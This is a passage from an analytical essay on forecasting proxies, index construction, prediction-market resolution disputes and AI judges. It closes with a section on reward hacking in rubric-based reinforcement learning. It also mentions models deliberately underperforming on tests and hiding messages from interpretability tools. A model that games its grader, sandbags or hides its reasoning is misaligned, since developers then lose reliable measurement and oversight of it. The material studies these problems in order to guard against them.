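The combined figure doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 even though the forecasts are the same in all three columns. None of these figures is a probability. A departure of 0.6 means that the crowd expects the metrics to move further than their history suggests, so tensions that were already dangerous and were expected to stay on trend would score zero.

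### Why the scenarios got no score

Page and colleagues could have averaged the predictors in the same way to get a number for each scenario, but they declined because they had too few metrics and predictors. They argued that a second round of averaging would magnify the errors from choosing and weighting the metrics and predictors, without adding enough insight to make up for it.

Their own figures show how large those errors could be. The departures for the five predictors were 0.6 for US-China tensions, 0.2 for the Defense Department's AI research, 0.2 for commercial AI research, −0.3 for skilled migration and 5.2 for remote work in technology. An analyst might count each departure as positive if it points towards a scenario and negative if it points away, then take a simple average.

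| Scenario | All its predictors | Without remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually Integrated | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Domestic & Securitized | −0.9 | 0.2 |

The first column makes Virtually Integrated the clear favorite, but Page and colleagues concluded that the other two scenarios were the most likely. The whole difference comes from one metric, the share of job advertisements for software engineers that allowed remote work, which was rising sharply during the pandemic. They were probably right not to let it decide the matter, but in doing so they relied on their own judgment rather than the crowd's.

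Experts can disagree even about whether an increase in a driver makes an outcome more or less likely. CSET later used Foretell to study the future of the Defense Department's relationship with Silicon Valley. It divided 17 officials, executives and other experts into those who expected the relationship to improve and those who didn't, and compared their forecasts with those of nearly 400 people on the platform. The optimists and pessimists differed significantly on three metrics, and the crowd agreed with the pessimists on all three. One metric was the revenue of the largest technology companies, which the optimists expected to be higher. But nearly half the optimists thought a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship, and none of the pessimists did. Even if forecasters could settle how much the companies will earn, a pessimist who accepted a higher revenue forecast would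 have no reason to become more hopeful about the relationship. The exercise was still useful because participants could see which of their disagreements a forecast might resolve.

INFER (2022), a larger forecasting program for US policymakers, absorbed Foretell, and RAND later took over INFER and then closed it. The archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative contains the forecasters' accuracy rankings and 298 scored questions. Nobody can score the 2025 scenarios in the same way, because Page and colleagues set no rule for deciding which had come true.

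A newer method leaves more of the combining to people. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (2026), Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, from RAND and Metaculus, feed the forecasts and the forecasters' reasons back into the written scenarios. When a question's outcome contradicts an assumption, the analysts reconsider the scenario and how they broke it down.

### A score for readiness

Metaculus does publish a combined number. Metaculus introduced its Indexes for questions that resist precise definition, such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030. The author of an index chooses the questions, gives each a weight, and decides whether a yes should move the score up or down. The score runs from −100 to 100 and is a weighted average of the forecasts. The simplest average with that range is

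index = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ(2pᵢ − 1) / Σ wᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that question i resolves yes, wᵢ is its weight, and sᵢ is 1 if a yes is good news and −1 if it is bad. The score is 100 if every question is certain to turn out well and −100 if every one is certain to turn out badly.

The questions on readiness came from a workshop in November 2024. The organizers asked participants to imagine that AGI would arrive in 2030 and that an oracle would answer three questions about the world just before AGI arrived. The group debated the suggestions and narrowed them to a shortlist, and then each participant had ten points to distribute. This process produced eight questions. Two tied for the highest weight in the preliminary results. One was about legislation requiring AI companies to follow their own safety policies, submit to outside audits and be transparent, and the other about a public list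 of AI safety incidents.

Metaculus took part of the idea from conditional trees, McCaslin and colleagues' method for finding informative questions, but wanted something quicker. An author doesn't have to estimate how much each answer would change anyone's beliefs, or even define "readiness" strictly. Metaculus says the weights can be "vibes-based" and hopes that readers will disagree with them. This seems a sensible way to start an argument about readiness, and all the choices are visible. The result is a much weaker measurement than the forecasts that go into it, because we can eventually check whether the incident list exists, but not whether it deserved the same weight as the legislation.

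Averaging also lets a good outcome on one question cancel a bad outcome on another. If all eight questions had equal weights and seven turned out well, the score would be 75, even if the eighth was the one safeguard that the others depended on.

### Equal weights are also weights

An index can avoid arguments over how to weight its questions by counting them equally. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) is the plain average of the probabilities of 39 events, which the political scientists of Bright Line Watch selected to cover six areas, from elections to the rule of law. The list published by Bright Line Watch includes whether at least two losing candidates for governor or senator will refuse to concede, and whether the authorities will send a current or former citizen to a prison abroad. A ten-point rise in either probability moves the index by the same amount, though few people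 would call the two events equally serious.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, Scott Alexander worries more about who chooses the questions. One question is whether the government will approve a large merger after someone connected with it spends money on, for example, a cryptocurrency linked to the president. He considers this a form of corruption that only Republicans have used so far, and sees no way to prove that the question writers searched equally hard for Democratic forms. He distrusts the index's figures for 2021 to 2024 for the same reason, since they come from applying questions written in 2025 to those years.

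He has more confidence in the index's movements. The forecast for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then fell to 39%, and a bias in a fixed list of questions can't easily explain that fall. He also expects the list to become fairer as it ages, since no one could have written it with the controversies of 2035 in mind. That is plausible, though an old list may also omit threats that have emerged since it was written.

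### Questions that move together

When two metrics have a common cause, counting both gives that cause extra weight. In 2020 the pandemic could have reduced both trade with China and the number of Chinese visa recipients without making the two governments any more hostile. Those two metrics accounted for 2.0 of the 2.5 total points used to calculate Foretell's average of 0.6.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, show how far this can distort a score. They imagine a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administration, using the same scale and equal weights for all three. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, teaching alone accounts for 66% of the variation in the overall score, and publications alone for only 23%. (The shares overlap, so they don't add up to 100%.) A professor could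 fairly complain that the dean values teaching almost three times as much as research, although the two have equal weights in the formula. When Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indexes, including the UN's Human Development Index, they found that stated weights hardly ever matched actual influence. Weights set by distributing points in a workshop probably don't match it either. For example, a question whose forecast stays near 3% for years barely moves an index, whatever its weight.

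Suppose the hospital board adds a second question to Q, asking whether a national newspaper will report at least five such intrusions. Both questions have a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the probability of C is 30%, and an attack would cost 20 million. If Q resolves no, the probability of C falls to 9% and the expected loss is 1.7 million, so the board should still buy the backups for 1 million. If the newspaper investigates independently and its question also resolves no, the probability falls to 2% and the expected loss to 0.4 million, so the board should not buy them. But if the newspaper only repeats the agency's announcements, the second no adds no information, and a board that treated it as independent evidence would wrongly decide against the backups.

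A combined score can hide this problem. Take eight equally weighted questions on readiness, each with a forecast of 50%. The index is 0. The chance that all eight turn out badly is 1 in 256 if the questions are independent, but 1 in 2 if one election decides them all. The workshop participants discussed how correlated their questions were, because they wanted them to be as independent as possible, but a reader can't tell this from the score. An index author could show the effect of correlation by publishing the range of likely final scores beside the average.

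### Missing drivers

When a problem is divided into parts, people are bad at noticing which parts are missing. In *Fault Trees*, a reprint of work from the 1970s, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) studied diagrams that sort the reasons a car won't start into branches, such as a faulty ignition or fuel system. In one study, mechanics estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full diagram, and others saw one with three main branches removed. The second group should have assigned all the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems", but participants in these studies were quite insensitive to the omissions. They also judged a cause more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one.

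An equally weighted index reproduces the second error automatically. If Foretell had counted aircraft and ship incursions separately, and both had been 0, its figure for tensions would have dropped from 0.6 to 0.5.

The first error is more dangerous for the board. A team might divide the cyber threat into attackers' skill, the number of attacks and the quality of hospitals' defenses, write ten good questions, and never mention the supplier whose software runs in all the board's hospitals. All ten could resolve favorably in the same year that the supplier's software shuts down the hospitals. The board could look for such gaps by asking somebody who hasn't seen the list to break down the request again. Direct forecasts of C would also help. If they rise while the ten questions look reassuring, the forecasters are worried about something the list doesn't cover.

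The democracy index has a check of this kind. Alongside the 39 questions, Bright Line Watch lists another on how its experts will rate American democracy from 0 to 100, and keeps it out of the average. If the experts' ratings fell sharply while the index stayed flat, the index might be missing a driver, or the experts might be biased.

### Effort spread thin

A longer list of questions is less likely to leave out a driver, but it demands more work from the same forecasters. About 1,900 people have forecast Metaculus's best-known question on AGI, while several questions in its series about the world five years after AGI have between 17 and 35 forecasters each. Alexander would like the democracy index to have more forecasters and more frequent updates from the existing ones.

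Suppose 90 people each have time for one question, and individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points. If all 90 answer the same question, the standard error of their average is 2.1 points. If they split evenly among 30 questions, the standard error for each question is 11.5 points. The average across all 30 is still as precise as before if people's errors are independent, so the overall figure may look reliable. But nobody could tell whether a ten-point jump on one question came from news about the driver it covers or from a new forecaster joining.

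AI forecasters could ease the shortage. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, standard AI models were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus's combined crowd forecasts by May 2026, even without tools built for forecasting. They can answer 30 questions as easily as one, although copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

### Twelve questions about AI strategy

In 2026 a FutureSearch researcher tried to automate the whole process of breaking large questions into smaller ones. He started with twelve questions about AI strategy, such as whether early superintelligent systems will be aligned and whether AI will concentrate power and wealth. AI models split these into narrower sub-questions, then used an adapted version of Bosse and colleagues' system to turn the sub-questions into questions with resolution criteria. He picked the three most promising for each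 original question, 36 in all, and had an AI agent divide each into ten research questions. For the five most interesting sets, agents did the research and produced a forecast.

He presents the following two conversions as successes. The wording here is condensed.

| Higher-level question | Forecastable proxy |
|---|---|
| Will international cooperation produce effective monitoring and enforcement to restrict dangerous uses of AI? | Will the US and China set up a joint working group by the end of 2027 to verify compliance with AI safety commitments? |
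| Will tools for examining a model's internal workings be able to detect hidden misaligned thinking in a superintelligent system before its release? | Will researchers demonstrate by 2027 that such a tool can decode messages a model has learned to hide, with over 70% accuracy? |

The first conversion leaves out "effective", "enforcement" and every other country. A working group could meet for years without inspecting anything. The proxy could also resolve no even if a group of other governments built a strict inspection system.

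The second proxy leaves out the superintelligent system and the deadline set by its release. It covers hidden messages instead of misaligned thinking, which a model might never put into a message. The 70% accuracy threshold also changes the question, because a tool that accurate may be a fine research result but far too unreliable for deciding whether to release a dangerous system. The researcher thinks 2027 is probably too early for this one. Both proxies would provide some evidence about the larger question, but the experiment did not estimate how much, and he did not combine the five forecasts into answers to any of the original twelve.

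He acknowledges several failures. One of his twelve questions was whether AI able to work out what is ethically best in the long run will arrive before AI that greatly changes the long-run future. Google's Gemini confused the first kind of AI with aligned AI, and even after a correction it gave too little weight to abilities such as philosophy and forecasting. Many finished questions mentioned outdated models or benchmarks that AI had already mastered. Others had needless restrictions, such as accepting a result only from a major laboratory or one particular paper's authors, or resolved too soon to be interesting. He used an automated step to fix these faults in the questions he took further.

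The later stages also had problems. Some sets of research questions omitted outside events, and some research reports listed loosely related experiments where the question required reasoning. One forecast was about whether an AI company would confirm that a model had, unprompted, deliberately underperformed on a test. The agent gave too much weight to the absence of such behavior in about 3,000 records examined by the UK AI Security Institute, and too little to how more capable models might behave over the next two years.

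He gave the models 9 out of 10 for identifying important sub-questions but only 6.5 for finding forecastable proxies, which tied with forecasting for the lowest mark. These scores are one person's impressions of examples he selected, and his company hopes to raise grants for the project. The low mark for proxies is still interesting because he had good reason to want that step to work. Newer models would probably do better.

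### Findings beside forecasts

The same researcher argues that an AI system shouldn't have to turn everything into a forecast. Human platforms do so, he says, because the people who run them only know how to motivate others with scorable questions. AI systems mostly follow instructions and don't need prizes. They could spend much of their time compiling data, making rough estimates, studying influential people and debating claims about the present, and he would give the results the same standing as forecasts. A shared store would link each conclusion to its evidence so that readers could check it and later work could reuse it. Questions answerable only in principle could receive as much effort as any others.

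This would recover a good deal for the hospital board. An agent could collect reports of how long other hospitals took to restore their systems, or find out which of the board's hospitals depend on the same supplier. Neither task has to become a yes-or-no question about next June, and either finding might change the board's decision more than the answer to Q would.

The weakness is that findings have no resolution date that would reveal errors. A forecaster who writes a persuasive but careless explanation eventually gets a poor Brier score, while the author of a careless research report may never learn that it was wrong. The researcher wants a large share of the computing spent on sources, failed searches for contrary evidence, and debate between AI systems. But his own agents sometimes listed experiments when they should have reasoned about them, and every source on such a list could be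 correct even though the reasoning was missing. The board would need somebody to check a random sample of the findings by hand, including whether they support the conclusion drawn from them.

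## Resolving the question and checking what the principal received

On 30 June the forecasters will learn how accurate they were about Q, but the hospital board may still not know whether Q was the right question. Several well-known failures were discovered only because a contract resolved strangely and people who had lost money complained.

### Missiles the Pentagon would not confirm

Tradesports resolved its North Korean missile contract as no even though the country launched seven missiles on 4 July 2006, because the US Department of Defense never confirmed that any of them had left North Korean airspace. In a letter published in National Review, a trader pointed out that the department had said all seven landed in the Sea of Japan, and that the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, had all but confirmed the remaining details on the record. When the trader wrote, the contract had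 last traded at 33.5 out of 100, which implies about a one-in-three chance of something that almost everybody following the matter knew had happened.

Most of the losses from this mismatch fell on traders who had bet on a launch. Gil may be right that the forecast was still useful to the people who wanted it, but only up to 4 July. After that, as skirchner (2006) observed in *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch*, the price probably depended more on confusion about the terms and on what the Pentagon was willing to disclose. Even if North Korea launched more missiles, the exchange was going to resolve the contract as no unless the Pentagon confirmed one of the launches. Anyone who checked the price in mid-July to see whether more launches were coming was therefore seeing a forecast of what the Pentagon would disclose.

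Peter (2006), in *Tradesports Claim Definition*, favored a suggestion that the exchange should have paid both sides. Another blogger, Chris Hibbert, had objected that this would encourage traders to protest every close call. Peter replied that they already had plenty of reason to, and that an exchange facing such payouts would explain its contracts better. Paying both sides moves the cost of a bad question to the organization that wrote it, which seems fair, but it works only where there is money to pay.

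### One election and two winners

After Venezuela's presidential election on 28 July 2024, the government announced that Nicolás Maduro had won, but the opposition published more credible figures showing a win for its candidate, Edmundo González. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024) compares how three platforms worded their questions.

| Platform | What the criteria relied on | Result |
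|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Primarily official information from Venezuela, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice" | González |
| Metaculus | Official results from the electoral council "or other credible sources" | Maduro |
| Manifold | Whoever the electoral council declared the winner | The wording pointed to Maduro |

Polymarket's question was ambiguous because its two sources gave different answers and the word "primarily" did not settle which should prevail. CriptoNoticias reports that Polymarket at first showed Maduro as the winner and then reviewed the result. Maduro's price fell from 84% to 57% over several days, although the voting was over. On 6 August, with $6.15 million bet, the market resolved to González, and people who had relied on the official result lost their money. The dispute was foreseeable, since the UN had found that Venezuela's 2018 election did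 not meet minimal conditions for a credible vote.

Manifold's wording was clear, but whether it matched the intended concept depends on the principal. A company that wanted to know which government it would be dealing with could use a forecast of the official declaration, but the same forecast would have badly misled a human rights group that wanted to know whom Venezuelans would vote for. The question writer would have needed a separate question for each.

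### A contract that excluded death

Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, ran a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office before 1 March 2026. US and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February. Traders who had bet on his departure expected $1 per contract, but Kalshi paid them the last price traded before his death was officially confirmed. DL News reports that this left them with little gain. Michigan Public (2026) explains that this exception for death kept Kalshi within US laws against markets that let people profit from death. *One Final(?) Look At Iran Prediction Markets* quotes Kalshi's chief executive as saying that the exception had been in the published rules from the outset. Perera (2026) reported in *Kalshi Is Sued Over 'Death Carveout' For Khamenei Trades* that traders sued, alleging that Kalshi had not disclosed the exception properly.

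This too was a mismatch, though a deliberate one with a good reason behind it. It also affects what the price meant before the strikes. Suppose that Khamenei had a 5% chance of leaving office alive by the deadline and a 15% chance of dying. The probability that he would leave office was then 20%. But the contract paid $1 only if he left alive, and roughly its own price, p, if he died, so a trader who had read the rules would pay

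p = 0.05 + 0.15p,

which gives about 6 cents. A foreign ministry that took 6% as the chance of a new supreme leader would have been wrong by a factor of more than three. Traders who had missed the exception would have paid up to 20 cents, giving the ministry a better forecast at their own expense. Judging by the outcry, there were many of them.

### Voting on a phone call

Polymarket sends its most persistent disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who have one vote per token. In March 2026 they had to decide whether Donald Trump had talked to Xi Jinping that month. About $12 million of contracts depended on the answer. Trump had told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed it.

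Devor (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* that the price of "yes" began climbing to 96.5% on the evening of 29 March, after a holder of roughly 10% of the votes announced a vote for "yes" in a chat room. There was no fresh news about a call. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved "no". The fault was ambiguity about what counted as evidence, and traders who had believed the president lost money because of it. A diplomat watching the price that evening would have seen near-certainty about a call, although traders were mainly predicting how the vote would go.

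There is a reasonable case for letting token holders decide, since according to *Mantic Monday* the token loses value if people stop trusting its verdicts, which gives every holder a reason to vote for the truth. But voters in the minority forfeit part of their stake to the majority, so voters also have a reason to predict one another's votes. In a random sample of 50 disputes, Devor found 36 in which voters had bet on the market they were judging, and in every case those voters sided with their bets. UMA's founder said these votes did not change any outcome. They don't prove dishonesty either, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is yes would both bet on it and vote for it.

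### Rules or intentions

All these disputes raise the question of whether a resolver should follow the wording or the intention behind it. In *Systematizing Epistemics*, David Manheim compares the choice to one in accounting, where American standards rely mostly on detailed rules and international ones more on broad principles. Rules limit what an untrustworthy person can do and let people predict the outcome. Forecasters therefore tend to want rules, while the people who use the forecasts want answers faithful to the question's purpose.

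Resolution rules can fail even when everybody is honest. A contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end relied on a federal agency's website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update the site until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Naming a source also lets people cheat by tampering with it. Another contract depended on an online map of the war in Ukraine, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, describes both cases in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*.

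Manheim recommends writing down a question's purpose and using it to settle ambiguities. One limit proposed in the discussion below his essay is that intent should not override clear wording. Under that rule, the missile contract would still have resolved to no. But Manheim also writes in the essay that if the criteria fail for reasons unrelated to the question's intent, predicting what happened should take priority over predicting reports about it, which would favor yes. One reader also pointed out that people can disagree about whether wording is clear.

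People can also disagree about a question's intention. In *north korean contract*, a 2006 discussion post, james wrote that the missile contract was meant to find out whether North Korea would fire in a way that showed clear aggression towards its neighbors, as judged by the Pentagon. On this reading, the Pentagon's silence was part of the answer. An arbiter who wanted to honor the contract's spirit would first have had to choose a reading of its purpose, after people had placed their bets. The board can avoid this by stating the purpose above Q's criteria: "The purpose of this question is to warn hospitals about attacks that would interrupt care."

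### A panel of experts

Expert judgment can also make new questions possible. In 2019, researchers with technical expertise in AI volunteered as the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, which offered to settle questions that no published source could. Suppose someone had asked in 2000 whether, by 2020, an AI system would play the board game Othello better than any human after learning only by playing against itself. The techniques probably existed by 2020, but nobody had built the system, so a strict resolver would have said no. A panel could instead judge whether someone who tried would have succeeded. It could also compare results on different tests, or say how promising a line of research looked three years later.

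The hospital board cannot look up whether backups would have saved the hospital, but a panel of engineers could examine an attack on a similar hospital and give a verdict.

The weakness is that forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgment. If they know that two of its three engineers distrust backups, their forecast will reflect those opinions as well as the evidence. The Council's founders saw this problem and wanted evaluators whose opinions would be harder to forecast than the underlying facts, so that forecasters would concentrate on the facts. That is hard to arrange when the purpose of the question is to obtain a judgment. Choosing the panelists at random from a large pool after forecasting closes would at least make it less useful to know their individual quirks.

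### AI judges

In the a16z crypto article, Hall proposes that an exchange choose an AI model and its exact instructions when a contract opens, and record both on a blockchain so that nobody can change them. The model owns no tokens and cannot take a bribe, and traders can inspect the arrangement before they bet. He grants that models make mistakes and that people could plant false stories in the sources a model reads. But he argues that a judge with known habits needn't be perfect, because traders can allow for them. (Hall works with the research lab of a16z, an investment firm that publishes the site.)

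Predictable mistakes are less of a problem for traders than for a principal. If the chosen model regularly misclassifies ordinary software failures as AI attacks, good forecasters will raise their forecasts to match. They will earn excellent scores, but the board relying on their forecasts will overestimate the threat.

AI judges might also handle vaguer questions. A platform could ask whether a particular AI system will call a project a failure, averaged over twenty runs, instead of whether people will generally consider it one. Forecasters could test the judge in advance on invented news reports, which they can't do with a committee. The board could use the same method to ask whether the threat to its hospitals had become "serious", without having to replace that word. The forecast would still rely on what the model means by "serious", so the directors should first check the model's verdicts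 on cases they have already judged.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested AI judges on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. The researchers ran five models with web access three times on each market and took each model's majority answer. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the final resolution on 89.6% of the markets, and GPT-4o agreed on 78.4%. Qwen Max, one of the better judges, gave the same answer all three times on 96% of them. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but that instruction can't guarantee that the models used no later reports.

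A bigger limitation is that the AI judge was measured against UMA's votes. A judge that agreed with UMA every time would also have repeated every mistake its voters made, including any caused by a conflict of interest. The 89.6% agreement is evidence that AI could replace the vote with little change in the results, but it doesn't show whether those results matched what anyone had wanted to know.

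AI judges do worse than people on ordinary questions too, at least in tests of older models. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), GPT-4o correctly resolved 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket markets and 99.7% of those about sports. The answers people submit to UMA are right 98.2% of the time. FutureSearch's resolvers fell in between, with an estimated error rate of 4.9% on a different set of questions.

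Combining models improves accuracy only a little. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models from different companies the same evidence on 1,189 Kalshi questions. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence raised this to 83.4%. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models stated confidently. The models also tended to get the same questions wrong.

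Kota's most useful result is about when to ask a person. On the 47% of questions where all three models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. Overall accuracy was 83.4%, so the vote must have been right on only about 71% of the rest. A platform could let the models settle the questions they confidently agree on and send the others to people. Questions with vague terms would probably go mostly to people, so this wouldn't save much human work for a principal with a vague request.

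### Why a low annulment rate is not reassuring

A mismatched question resolves clearly, so nobody needs to annul it. The missile contract on Tradesports, for example, clearly resolved to no under its own rules. FutureSearch's estimated annulment rate of 3.9%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, is therefore evidence only about ambiguity and missing data.

A writer can even lower the annulment rate by making mismatches more common, as would probably happen if Q counted only formal agency reports.

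Low dispute rates have the same weakness. Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote in the previous twelve months. That average covers thousands of questions about sports and prices, where the answer is seldom in doubt. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* argues that disputes are far more likely on controversial events, where a trustworthy answer would be most valuable. A commenter replied that traders can allow for the risk in their prices, since they will be on the lucky side of a dispute about as often as the unlucky one. That may satisfy someone with thousands of bets, but the board has only one question, so it has no other resolutions to offset a bad one.

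Software that predicts disputes doesn't solve this either, and the evidence that it can predict them is mixed. Wen and colleagues showed four models the rules of equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, and the best model classified 57% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* reports a better result. A model graded 10,000 sets of contract rules on ten possible flaws, and a second program learned from the grades which contracts people had disputed. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the second program identified the disputed one about three times in four. That training may explain the difference, though the grading model might also have remembered some famous disputes. Both studies tested whether software could find contracts that people would dispute. Such software could pass a contract that names a source and defines every term but covers something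 its principal doesn't care about.

### An audit by the principal

Finding mismatches requires comparing the resolution with what the principal thinks happened. Before forecasting starts, the board should write down what C means and how it would judge a few boundary cases, so that it can't quietly change its mind later. After the year C covers, an auditor who hasn't seen how Q resolved should use the hospitals' outage records to judge whether C occurred. An auditor who knew that the agency had reported seven intrusions might be quicker to blame an unexplained outage on AI, which would make Q seem to match C better than it did.

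One board produces one such comparison a year, so a platform would have to collect them from many principals. The table shows an invented audit of 200 questions.

| | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Annulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended concept came true | 42 | 18 | 1 |
| Intended concept did not come true | 17 | 119 | 3 |

Only 2% of the questions were annulled, but the principal got the wrong answer from 35 of the 196 that resolved (18%). The estimated hit rate is 42/60 = 70% (95% interval 57% to 80%), and the estimated false-alarm rate is 17/136 = 12.5% (95% interval 8% to 19%). The board could use estimates like these instead of guesses in the formula for turning a forecast of Q into a probability of C.

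The platform should use figures for questions similar to Q, though. It might find a high hit rate for questions about published statistics and a low one for official announcements, and the average would fit neither. It also has to audit a random sample of questions. If it audits only those that principals complain about, it will overestimate the problem, and if it relies on satisfied clients to volunteer, it will underestimate it.

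Auditors also make mistakes, and random mistakes usually make a proxy look worse. Suppose a proxy's true hit rate is 80% and its true false-alarm rate is 10%, the concept comes true 30% of the time, and auditors misjudge one case in twenty. The measured hit rate would be 72%, and the measured false-alarm rate 12%. Having two people judge some of the cases separately would let the platform roughly estimate this effect.

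The audit should also record whether the forecast changed what principals did. The platform can ask them to write down their intended choice before they see the forecast, then record what they actually chose. If it asks only afterwards, principals may give answers that make the platform or themselves look good. Suppose that 20 of the 200 choices changed, and that 8 of those 20 questions later resolved against the intended concept. The error rate would be 40% on the questions that influenced a decision, more than twice the overall rate, and the platform could investigate those eight first.

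A forecast may change a principal's choice for the worse. To find out whether the forecasts improved decisions, the platform could withhold them from a random half of the principals for a while and compare how the two groups fared. This would be slow, and some clients would object. It would be simpler to ask users whether the official answer matched what they had wanted to know, but neither Wen and colleagues nor Kota asked any user of a forecast this.

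## When a measurable substitute is used to train or supervise an AI system

A model may write thousands of draft briefings during training, too many for a hospital board to judge, so developers replace the open-ended instruction with something a computer can score. Software can check some answers directly, such as the solution to an equation or a program that has to pass certain tests. For open-ended work, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another AI model, the grader, marks as met or not met. AI companies do something similar when they turn a broad worry about AI into a threshold for taking extra precautions.

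### From a request to a rubric

Suppose the board asks an AI system to "write the board a useful briefing on this threat". The table shows an invented rubric for that request.

| Criterion | Points | What goes unscored |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a probability that the board's hospitals will lose their systems | 3 | Whether the probability is any good |
| Describes at least three recent attacks on hospitals | 2 | Whether those hospitals resemble the board's |
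| States what an attack would cost | 2 | Whether the figure is an average or only typical |
| Explains how offline backups work | 2 | Whether the directors already know |
| Mentions limits of the evidence | 1 | Whether those limits matter to the decision |
| Makes a claim without citing a source | −2 | Whether the cited sources support the claims |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way of adding up such marks:

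score = (points for good features present + points for bad features avoided) / total points, ignoring minus signs

A thirty-page briefing that satisfies every criterion scores 12/12. A one-page briefing might give a sourced probability and both directors' cost figures, then point out that the directors' real disagreement is over how long an outage would last, and that records of the group's last outage could largely settle it. That briefing scores 7/12, although the board would probably find it more useful. The rubric gives no points for leaving things out or for noticing what the directors disagree about, and its writer could add such criteria only after thinking of them.

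### Why a small mismatch can grow

Forecasters seldom affect how well Q tracks C, because the cyber agency makes the same announcements whatever they predict, but training does affect how well a rubric tracks good work. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to each request, the grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Any answers that score well only because of a flaw in the rubric also become more common.

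Suppose that one draft in a hundred is useless but gets a perfect score through such a flaw, and that no good draft scores as high. An auditor who checked random drafts would find nothing wrong with 99% of them. But if somebody picks the highest-scoring of n drafts, the chance of picking a useless one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 10% for ten drafts, 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred. Training applies this kind of selection again and again. A hit rate or false-alarm rate measured on a model's answers before training may therefore be badly wrong afterwards.

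### Training on medical and scientific rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured this growth. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical requests and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 scientific ones, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and another a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies then checked the grader's marks. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just started to credit and calculated the share that all three checking models rejected.

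| | Weak grader, first check | Weak grader, end of training | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The training score kept rising under the weak grader, even though most of the newly credited improvements were false. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of what it had gained.

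The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: giving credit for meeting only part of a criterion (36%), for something the answer only implied (35%), and for a near miss, such as covering the right topic without making the required claim (29%). The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

A better grader cannot make up for a rubric that omits something important. The three frontier models preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong grader to those of the original model on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

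The rubrics' contents may explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, and about 9% was for being correct or avoiding something. It is easier to list the facts a briefing should contain than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and contained more false claims. But this evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained only one model in each configuration, so they could not measure how much the results vary from run to run.

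Several newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a model might game a rubric and repairs the rubric before training, much as a question writer uses boundary cases. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between answers, as would happen once every briefing described three attacks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so the model can't rely on one template. But dropping criteria doesn't add any that the rubric lacks, and a simulation will probably miss a quality that only this board cares about.

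### What speaks for rubrics

A grader's overall impression is also a proxy. One grader may be impressed by a confident tone and another by detail, and neither has to say so. A rubric's criteria are written down, so a board can read and correct them before training begins.

There is also evidence that AI graders can apply rubrics consistently. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their three frontier models agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as human graders agree with one another. As for training results, *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) found that a model trained on its own rubric-based marks improved on hard tasks. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) describes rubric scores as more robust than overall scores from a language model. Viswanathan and colleagues, whom Mahmoud and colleagues cite, put their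 conclusion in a title: *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*. (A reward model is a model trained to give each answer a single overall score.)

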